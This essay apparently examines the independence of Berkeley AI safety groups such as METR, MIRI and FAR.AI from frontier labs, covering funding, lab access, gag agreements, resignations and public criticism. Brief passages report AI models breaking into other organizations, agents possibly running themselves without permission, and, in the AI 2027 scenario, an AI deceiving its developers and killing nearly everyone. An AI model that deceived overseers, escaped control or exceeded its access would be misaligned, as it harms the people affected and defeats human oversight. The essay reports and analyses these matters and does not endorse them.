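Measurements like these are supposed to affect what companies do. In September 2023 METR described the idea of a responsible scaling policy, in which a developer says in advance what safeguards it will need once its models reach a given level of ability. By February 2025 METR had listed eight companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that had published safety policies of this general kind. MIRI's researchers never had that sort of influence over how a frontier lab described its obligations.

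### Why METR needs the labs

Anyone can buy access to a public model and test it, but labs use their strongest models internally before releasing them. An agent that writes a company's code or helps run its experiments could cause trouble long before its release. To judge that risk, METR has to know what the unreleased model can do, what the company lets it do and who monitors it.

METR gets access to some models shortly before release, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. It had greater access for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, in which it examined whether agents inside AI companies could set themselves running without permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how the companies used them, according to METR's *Progress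 Report* (2026).

In October Anthropic went further, announcing "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six had received company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. METR, the leading example of Berkeley's growth, now does some of its most important work in San Francisco.

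One result of this access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the work. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. This was roughly half a year's work for one person, at a company with 5,300 employees.

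METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup, but was quite unsure of this.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove nonpublic information, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was to protect secrets that could help other developers move faster. METR could still give its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made cuts, and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. This is much better than undisclosed cuts, but the public still has to trust METR about the most important part.

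The terms of an earlier, lighter review had been worse. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions.

METR also has to keep many secrets. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes its six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model METR is testing, and they use a codename for it. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and, in a separate incident, probed its systems. It believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

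MIRI had also withheld results from its readers, but it chose that policy itself and could have dropped it at any time. METR agrees to secrecy in exchange for access, and it can't publish a lab's information just because it thinks the public ought to see it.

### What METR takes and what it refuses

METR says it has never accepted funding from an AI company, but it does accept large numbers of free tokens, the small pieces of text by which labs charge for the use of their models. It uses the tokens for testing and for its own research and engineering.

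METR has tightened its rules on donations from lab employees. In 2025 Barnes wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR would accept them within limits, such as excluding senior decision-makers and keeping these donations below half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by frontier lab employees or at their direction.

METR turns down money from lab employees on principle, which is expensive because the labs are also driving up the salaries it has to pay. Barnes explained that METR has to follow increasingly technical arguments about why a model is safe, so it needs people who could otherwise work at a lab and has to pay them accordingly.

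METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced the organization's first large grant, a joint award with the research institute RAND from a funding program run by the conference organization TED. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. Its donors include foundations, people at the trading firm Jane Street and the UK government's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from advising the European Union's AI Office.

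### The donors behind the growth

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, remains the most important funder of the Berkeley groups taken together. It has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). It was Redwood's main early funder and is one of FAR.AI's principal supporters. It also supported ARC when METR was still part of ARC, but METR no longer names it as a direct donor.

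The more than $30 million committed to FAR.AI in 2025 came from five main sources, including Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a research center at Georgetown University and the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, supports the AI Safety Fund. Some of the money FAR.AI uses to look for flaws in AI systems may therefore come from the companies that build them. METR's rule against company funding would presumably keep it from taking the same grant.

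Berkeley's nonprofits had financial ties to Anthropic's investors well before the company went public. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, was an early investor. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first funding round. Both men had funded AI safety work for years before they could have profited from Anthropic, so it is unlikely that they fund these groups to protect an investment. But a nonprofit that annoyed funders with ties to Anthropic would still have few other places to apply for money.

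### What Anthropic's share sale has paid for so far

On 18 November 2026 Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each, raising a record $81.3 billion. Press reports soon described an enormous gift to charity. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) separates what donors have promised from what they have given, and hardly any of the promised money has reached a charity.

| Source | Amount | Position in late November 2026 |
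|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards | $40 million | Given |
| Anthropic's commitment to Bay Area nonprofits through 2027 | $50 million | First $500,000 distributed |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $74 billion in shares | Shares transferred to a company Anthropic owns; no timetable for grants |
| Employees' pledged shares | About $23 billion (estimate) | Most employees cannot yet sell or give most of their shares |
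| Anthropic's match for those pledges | About $53 billion (estimate) | Depends on the pledges and the share price |
| Co-founders' pledge of 80% of their equity | About $112 billion | Revocable; recipients undecided |

The first $500,000 for Bay Area nonprofits went to a food bank, a shelter, the San Francisco charity GLIDE and the firefighters' toy program. None of the gifts Canelakes lists went to a Berkeley AI safety group.

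Anthropic employees are the most likely source of money for such groups, and about half of them take part in the company's donation program. If the $23 billion estimate is right, that is nearly $9 million per participant before any company contribution. Many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Even then, they may use donor-advised funds, which let people take the tax deduction immediately and choose a charity later. US law sets no deadline for paying the money out.

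Some Anthropic employees may have given earlier. In February 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* reported a plan to let some staff sell shares privately, and people don't have to announce donations of their own money. In *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg also found a large non-cash expense in the figures Anthropic showed investors before the sale, and took it as a sign of donations to come. Such an expense shows that the program has a real cost to shareholders, but not that any nonprofit has received money it can spend.

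Even a small part of this money would transform the field. If 1% of the estimated employee pledges and matches went to Berkeley's safety nonprofits, they would receive about $760 million, more than seven times the recent commitments to METR and FAR.AI combined. But that figure depends on a volatile share price and the donors' intentions. Employees also care about global health and animal welfare, and charities in those fields are also seeking their donations.

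METR's rule prevents it from accepting this money directly, but it may still benefit indirectly. Its donors include pooled funds, such as those of Longview Philanthropy, whose managers choose the recipients. If an Anthropic employee gave to a pool and its managers independently chose METR, the gift might not count as made at the employee's direction. And if lab employees funded Redwood or FAR.AI, other donors would have more left for METR.

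### Friends, tokens and access

The blogger SE Gyges doubts that any of this amounts to independence. Gyges (2026) answers "No" to the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a response to Dario Amodei's proposal to place evaluators such as METR inside AI companies. Amodei had compared these evaluators to the supervisors that governments place in banks.

The first objection is based on METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, which also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks the people at METR who deal with Anthropic would fail the independence rules for accountants.

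Friendships and shared offices connect most of Berkeley's safety groups with the labs, and they helped METR understand the companies well enough to test them.

Gyges also argues that tokens are a form of payment because labs sell them. METR can't pay salaries with tokens, and Gyges doesn't suspect it of reselling them. The greater danger is that a lab could stop providing them. Barnes listed free model access among METR's conflicting incentives and said METR was "definitely not immune" to such pressures.

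Another accusation concerns $10 million that METR received through a RAND program funded by Coefficient Giving. Gyges suspects that everyone understood the money would end up at METR, but admits having no proof. Even if the suspicion is right, $10 million is a small part of what METR has raised, and Coefficient Giving is a different organization from Anthropic.

The objection about power is harder to answer. Bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas Anthropic can tell METR's staff to leave. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not intended to claim that it audited anyone or provided "meaningful oversight". That is a fair reply to people who expect too much of METR, but it also concedes most of Gyges's case against Amodei's comparison.

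Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, finds the same charities and former lab employees repeatedly across the wider network of evaluators. The test in METR's conflict-of-interest policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman suggests imagining that the companies were BP and Shell, and that a charity funded by their investors paid for the inspectors. Most people would trust those inspectors less, however honest each of them was.

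Replacing METR with an evaluator from outside the Berkeley scene would bring other problems. Anthropic also hired the consulting firm Accenture, which has no roots there, but Anthropic pays it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that Anthropic itself thought pooled or government funding would be better. Few organizations with the necessary skills have so far avoided both the labs' money and their social circle.

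In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) doubts that the field is ready for auditing. Accountants check a company's books against settled rules, but there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Cotra would rather companies publish the evidence, so that people don't have to rely on anyone's private judgment. The redactions in METR's Anthropic study show that companies are still far from doing this.

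FAR.AI tries to stay independent by having many funders, so that it can continue its research if one withdraws. This makes it less vulnerable to a single donor's decisions than Resolution, which has one large grant. The protection is weaker if several of FAR.AI's donors depend on the success of the same companies.

METR's published disagreements are better evidence of its independence than any statement of principle. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic allowed METR to publish this while METR's staff had desks at the company. Nobody yet knows what would happen if METR found a danger serious enough to stop a profitable release.

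The prospect of a future job is a subtler pressure. METR recruits people whom the labs would also like to hire, and an evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason to soften criticism of the company. METR's conflict disclosure policy can cover friendships and past employers, but it can hardly cover ambitions that people keep private.

METR relies on Anthropic's cooperation to study the company's unreleased models, and it expects danger to appear first in unreleased models. Without that cooperation, METR would still have its staff, its donors and every public model it could afford to test.

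## Public criticism of the labs and where it comes from

METR's dependence on the labs limits what it can publish. People who need nothing from a lab can criticize it bluntly, but they usually know less about it. Public criticism of OpenAI and Anthropic has grown, and since 2024 much of it has come from people who work at the labs or have just left, which suggests that the best-informed critics did not fall silent when they joined. Outsiders who read a lab's safety plans closely year after year are harder to find.

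### OpenAI's exit agreements

A non-disparagement agreement is a contract in which a person promises not to criticize a present or former employer. Companies often offer departing employees extra money to sign one, but OpenAI threatened to take away vested equity from those who left without signing. Its staff received part of their pay as equity, which vested, or became theirs, after a set period.

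The reporter Kelsey Piper revealed the terms of OpenAI's exit agreements in *Vox* in May 2024. According to MIRI's summary, former employees who signed could never criticize OpenAI or admit that they had signed. The equity at stake was often most of what they had earned at the company. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and shared the details with Piper.

OpenAI had used these agreements since at least 2019, which makes the earlier record hard to interpret. A researcher who left quietly in 2021 may have had no complaints, or may have signed an agreement that barred them from explaining their silence.

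OpenAI backed down within days, and its executives told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements. Sam Altman wrote on X that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the clause, and that it embarrassed him. OpenAI removed the promise not to criticize the company from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from it, except those it had also promised not to criticize. Even if OpenAI never took back any equity, former employees had to decide whether to speak without knowing that it wouldn't.

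### Anthropic's severance terms

Anthropic put non-disparagement terms in the severance agreements it offered some departing staff. Co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed this on LessWrong in July 2024. He said Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested equity and had begun removing them that June. He added that people who had signed were free to say so, and that the company would not enforce the terms against anyone raising safety concerns. He regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether signers could mention the terms.

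According to the summary in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critic of Anthropic called a co-founder's statement that the agreements were ambiguous "a straightforward lie", citing former employees who said the gag clauses were explicit. The critic also thinks Anthropic stopped using such clauses only because of the scandal at OpenAI.

Both sides agree that the terms existed and that Anthropic began dropping them after OpenAI's became public. Anthropic's were milder, because people who refused to sign lost severance pay but kept the equity they had earned. If Anthropic's agreements also required secrecy, however, they would have hidden criticism as OpenAI's did.

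### Equity and loyalty

Equity can discourage criticism even without such a contract. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, gave up his equity to leave. It would have vested two months later, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). This is an ordinary condition of employment, and Coxon would have lost the same amount if he had said nothing publicly. But unvested equity gives people a reason to stay, and most people are more careful about what they say of an employer while they still work there.

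In 2025, California passed a law meant to protect AI whistleblowers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards. The law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and it protects reports made to the authorities or within the company. Coxon probably would not have qualified because he trained models, and he made his complaint on X, which is not one of the protected channels.

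Employees' loyalty to a lab is harder to measure than their equity in it. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter calling for his return, though at least one later had second thoughts. Before he was fired, Altman had reportedly tried to remove board member Helen Toner over an academic paper that he considered too critical of OpenAI's commitment to safety. Employees who heard about this could have concluded that publishing criticism was risky.

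*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes loyalty at Anthropic from the perspective of a former employee who lost it. Zarkesh says he joined in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and quit about two years later. He argues that people who trust Anthropic more than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes each compromise on safety easier to justify. He adds that they also have a reason to think badly of the rivals, because Anthropic's staff would find it much harder to defend speeding up the race if OpenAI's leaders turned out to be just as worried about AI.

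Zarkesh says he did not realize how much this had affected his thinking until he left and talked to hundreds of people outside. If he is right, critics who join a lab may lose their objections without anyone silencing them. But his is only one account, and people who quit also have reasons to believe that those who stayed are fooling themselves.

Some employees express disagreement with their bosses through political donations. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wanted Alex Bores, a supporter of state AI safety laws, to lose a congressional primary in New York. Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* that OpenAI's largest employee donors gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him. Anthropic's workers and executives had similar donation patterns to each other. That may show pressure to conform, but a company that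 supports safety laws will also attract people who like them.

### MIRI's criticism

Since MIRI turned from research to campaigning, it has had no lab contracts that criticism could put at risk. Its staff are free to say what they think of the labs, but they know roughly what any careful reader of the news knows.

In November 2026, Nate Soares addressed the labs' usual defense in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). The labs' leaders admit that superintelligence might destroy humanity, but say they cannot stop the race and can at least run it more safely than others. Soares is unsure whether building the technology on those grounds is moral, but he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to race.

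He thinks Anthropic's leaders fail this test partly because they are evasive in public. When Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei replied that Anthropic had not been Coxon's main concern. Coxon disavowed this almost immediately.

Soares needed only Amodei's public statements to make this argument, which does not depend on the details of Anthropic's safety work. MIRI wants every frontier lab to stop, so it has little reason to spend months explaining how one of them could improve its plan.

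MIRI has tried to bring its criticism to San Francisco, where the labs are based. In the summer of 2026, MIRI's *Announcing* invited readers to a "Stop the AI Race" march in the city. It also reported that Neil deGrasse Tyson declared his support for a treaty banning superintelligence at the end of the debate Soares took part in. Winning over a famous astrophysicist is a success for a public campaign, but it does not oblige either lab to act.

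### The AI Futures Project

Kokotajlo had worked on governance at OpenAI and had never signed away his right to criticize the company. His Berkeley nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published its best-known forecast, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. *AI 2027* describes, month by month, how a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own AI research.

In the story, each generation of AI helps build the next, until the researchers can no longer follow what their systems are doing. They then find signs that the latest one is deceiving them. The story has two endings. In one, the company races on because a Chinese rival is close behind, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and goes back to systems it can understand better, but a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

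AI 2027 criticizes a whole way of running a lab through a made-up company, without having to prove that any real lab behaved like this. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore had no specific charge to answer. Many people outside the field read the scenario, including Vice President JD Vance, who said so in an interview. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI had a more definite effect, since it led the company to change its contracts and made it easier for later critics to speak.

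### AI Lab Watch

The most detailed outside criticism of the labs' safety plans came from one person, Stein-Perlman. In April 2024 he launched AI Lab Watch, a website that listed what AI companies should do to prevent a catastrophe and scored them on whether they were doing it. He called the project "unincorporated, unfunded" and "just me" (Stein-Perlman, 2024, *Introducing AI Lab Watch*).

He worked from public documents, including the companies' safety policies, their test reports and Anthropic's certificate of incorporation. The final scorecard covered seven companies. These are the highest scores that any of them received in five of its categories:

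| What the company should do | Highest score |
|---|---|
| Do and share safety research | 70% |
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | 44% |
| Prepare to prevent catastrophic misuse | 14% |
| Prepare for models that scheme against their developers | 8% |
| Prepare to protect models from the most capable state hackers | 5% |

Stein-Perlman warned that the scores and weights were largely judgment calls, and asked readers to trust his words more than his numbers. The pattern is still informative, because the companies did best at publishing research, which also helps their reputation, and worst at preparing for dangers that had not yet fully arrived.

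In June 2025 he argued that the companies' reports on dangerous capabilities mostly did not support their conclusions. A company might report, for example, that its model could not help someone make a biological weapon. An outsider can check whether the tests were hard enough to justify that claim, but doing so takes expertise and many hours of dull reading. In AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard*, he described his new site as "approximately the only analysis" of such testing that he knew of.

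Three months after that June post, Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch, saying he might return to it or hand it over to someone else. He then began researching opportunities for donors. The work was fragile because it depended on one person's continued interest. He had not taken a lab job, so his case does not fit the theory that the labs hired their critics away.

Other people still grade the labs. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute rated eight companies on safety and gave few grades higher than a C (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*). A report card once or twice a year is useful to journalists and politicians, but it doesn't replace someone who reads each new test report when it comes out and explains where the reasoning fails.

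### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, also based in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and called on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power". They criticized Anthropic more than its rivals because, in their view, it uses a reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public.

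*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the organizers' three main charges against Anthropic. The first is that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, but presents it to investors as one of its main advantages. The second is that in February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause on its own if it could not make its models safe enough. The third is that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

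The organizers relied on public evidence. The second charge is the easiest to confirm, because Zarkesh mentions the same change and Amodei has defended it. The lobbying charge is more open to dispute, because Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of California's law than the one that passed.

The signers include Steven Pinker, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and three Fields medalists. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed, as did the leaders of several groups that want to pause AI development. A coalition this broad attracts attention, but its members could agree only on what was wrong with Anthropic, not on what the company should do next.

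People from the old Berkeley scene signed too, including Soares and Geoffrey Irving of Resolution, whose founders had wanted to be free to raise an alarm. Signing could hurt Resolution, because Irving was criticizing a company whose coding agents it uses and whose staff may become donors. The executive director of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI also signed, as did several other people at the university.

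The site displays about 90 names. None of those people lists METR, Redwood, FAR.AI or ARC as an employer, or a current job at OpenAI or Anthropic. Researchers at the four nonprofits may disagree with the statement, and METR has an obvious reason not to declare a verdict on a company it evaluates. Still, the people in Berkeley who know most about Anthropic's models are missing from the list. Some of them may have added their names later, since more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

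The timing suggests the organizers hoped to influence investors, but the share sale went ahead at a record size. The statement could still affect recruitment or how politicians treat Anthropic, though neither effect would be visible within a few weeks.

### Amodei's defense

Anthropic gave its fullest answer to these charges in October, before the statement, when Amodei replied at length to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Calvin had listed nine of the company's actions that he found hard to reconcile with its talk of safety, including making enormous deals for computing power, weakening its pause policy, and telling Congress in a letter that Claude's break-ins at other organizations resulted from a misconfiguration.

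*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's reply. He said the computing deals were ordinary business and that the company needed the policy changes for flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter to Congress better. He answered Calvin's list with costly steps the company had taken for safety, such as delaying a model, refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies and adding strong safeguards against biological weapons to its products.

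Amodei argued that most of what Calvin disliked followed from a strategy Anthropic had held for years. The strategy is to show that a company can build AI responsibly, so that competitors have to match it. He believes this works far better when the responsible company is at the frontier. He also wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't get "harshly criticized basically every day".

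This is a better answer than most companies give their critics, but it doesn't resolve Zarkesh's objection. If Anthropic is useful because it stays at the frontier, then almost anything that keeps it there can count as serving safety. Critics would need to know in advance what Anthropic would refuse to do even if refusing meant falling behind. The old promise to pause was the clearest example of such a commitment.

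### The leaked bill

Part of Calvin's list concerned a draft federal law on AI that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Politico* published the leaked text on 16 October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, published three days later, Hashim (2026) found the draft much weaker than a bill already before Congress. He argued that it might make the release of a dangerous model legally harder to stop. Mowshowitz objected that the draft would override so many state laws that passing nothing might be as good.

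Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that by 20 October Anthropic had promised to revise the draft. Critics won this concession in four days by reading the text closely. They had an unusual advantage because, once the bill leaked, anyone with legal knowledge could check it line by line. The evidence behind a lab's claim that its model is safe is usually longer, more technical and partly secret. Anthropic also needed the support of safety advocates in Congress, and would probably have been slower to revise something that affected only its own research.

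### Brundage and Adler leave OpenAI

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. He had been its head of policy research and then its senior adviser on AGI readiness, and had advised the executives and the board on how prepared they were. He concluded that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this.

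Brundage left OpenAI partly to publish. He thought it reasonable for a company to put some limits on what its researchers could write, and had helped draft OpenAI's rules, but for him the limits had "become too much". He wanted to work on policy at a nonprofit, and OpenAI offered to support this. Outside the company he could argue more freely for positions its leaders might dislike, such as the view that treating AI as a race between democracies and autocracies makes everyone more likely to cut corners on safety.

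In his farewell message, he told colleagues that people nearly always overestimate the downsides of raising concerns. That doesn't quite fit his reasons for leaving, but a company can encourage internal debate without the public hearing it, and he may have meant that speaking up inside OpenAI was easy even though publishing was not.

When Miles Brundage left OpenAI, the company closed its AGI readiness team and moved the members to other teams. His resignation gave the public a well-informed critic, but it did not visibly make the company take AGI readiness more seriously.

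Steven Adler, a safety researcher, left OpenAI soon afterward. Fortune (2025) reported his view that the race to AGI was a "very risky gamble" and that no lab had solved alignment. By then, this was familiar criticism from former OpenAI staff. They could describe the company's attitude and their own fears, but said little about particular models, whose details were presumably still confidential.

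### Coxon leaves Anthropic

Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on the evening of 8 September 2026, California time. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, when it learns from huge amounts of text. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to do it.

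Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Five days later, paddo (2026) reported in *I Agree With Jacob* that they had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had received. Views count some people more than once, but the difference is too large for that to explain.

Coxon mainly revealed that people building AI were privately as frightened as they sometimes sounded in public. He published no documents and described no particular safety failure. Two senior colleagues quickly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who had moved from MIRI to Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote in a personal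 capacity that the most senior employees were the most concerned.

Hubinger's post counts against the theory that critics go quiet when they join a lab. Anyone at MIRI would find it hard to say something much more damning about Anthropic's research. But Hubinger did not conclude that Anthropic should stop, and its leaders also talk about extinction. He could hardly have kept working there if he had joined Coxon in urging researchers at the labs to "call for different conditions" and then organized them to do it.

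City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported Anthropic's official response, which was that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The company cited its responsible scaling policy as evidence, but this did not resolve the complaint that it had removed the promise to pause from that policy seven months earlier. Amodei instead said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". This was disarming, but it did not address Coxon's central complaint, since Amodei went on building the technology.

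Politicians reacted faster than the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Representative Lori Trahan, who had already proposed regulating advanced models, told Congress to "get off the sidelines", according to *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026). Both had favored regulation before Coxon resigned, so his resignation mainly gave them an opportunity to push for it.

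### The employees' letter

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. In September, Nolan put the number at more than 1,300 and said the signers included senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

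In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, signed a letter asking AI companies to let staff warn the public about risks. The current OpenAI employees among them signed anonymously. Two years later, roughly a hundred times as many people signed their names to a letter about slowing down, and most of them presumably kept their jobs.

The second letter was safer to sign. The first accused the signers' own employers of keeping the public in the dark, while the second asked governments to help every company slow down together. An employee could support that and still believe their own lab was the best in the industry. The number of signatures on the second letter is therefore strong evidence of worry inside the labs, but much weaker evidence that employees feel free to attack their employers.

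The letter had authority because its signers knew from their daily work how quickly the labs were automating research. According to Nolan, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training while they investigated their models' break-ins, partly in response to such concerns. Huamani says they paused some evaluations, a smaller step. OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August, a month after the letter.

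Zarkesh praises both Anthropic and OpenAI for steps they took in the fall. He credits Anthropic with delaying its next large training run and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. He credits OpenAI with publishing its models' perplexity losses, which measure how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. A falling loss is a rough sign of a stronger model, so labs could use it to agree on a limit to how quickly their models improve, but they usually keep the numbers private. Zarkesh warns that pretraining loss is a poor guide to how much harm a model could do, and that OpenAI may favor this measure out of self-interest. The break-ins, the letter, Coxon's posts and pressure from politicians all came within a few months, so nobody can say how much the letter contributed to either lab's decision.

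### Why close reading is scarce

Criticism of the labs' motives, politics and willingness to gamble has clearly grown. So has criticism from insiders, at least about the general danger. The evidence is decent because resignations, letters and statements are public and can be counted. But the labs also became far larger and more powerful, which brings any company more critics. Nobody has measured whether criticism grew as fast as the labs' influence.

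It is harder to show that close technical criticism by outsiders became scarcer. Stein-Perlman made his remark about the "only analysis" in May 2025, while he was still doing the work, so there was very little such criticism to lose. METR now publishes more thorough reviews than he could have written, but with the labs' cooperation and under their confidentiality terms.

Detailed independent criticism still appears. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, November 2026), which takes about 38 minutes to read, begins with the best case for the company. CA23 thinks Anthropic means to race to the most capable AI it can control, pause to spend its lead on alignment research, and then continue. One of CA23's objections is that Anthropic's lead will probably be less than a month, so it would have to solve the hardest part of alignment in a few weeks or let a competitor overtake it.

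CA23 had to infer this plan from Anthropic's behavior. An employee might know whether the inference is right but be unable to say. Readers also can't tell from the pseudonym whether CA23 is an outsider.

The labs have probably hired many of the people who could do this sort of close reading well, but that is only part of the explanation. The work is slow and rarely attracts as much attention as a resignation, and hardly anyone pays for it. Donors have committed large sums to METR and FAR.AI, while AI Lab Watch started with no funding.
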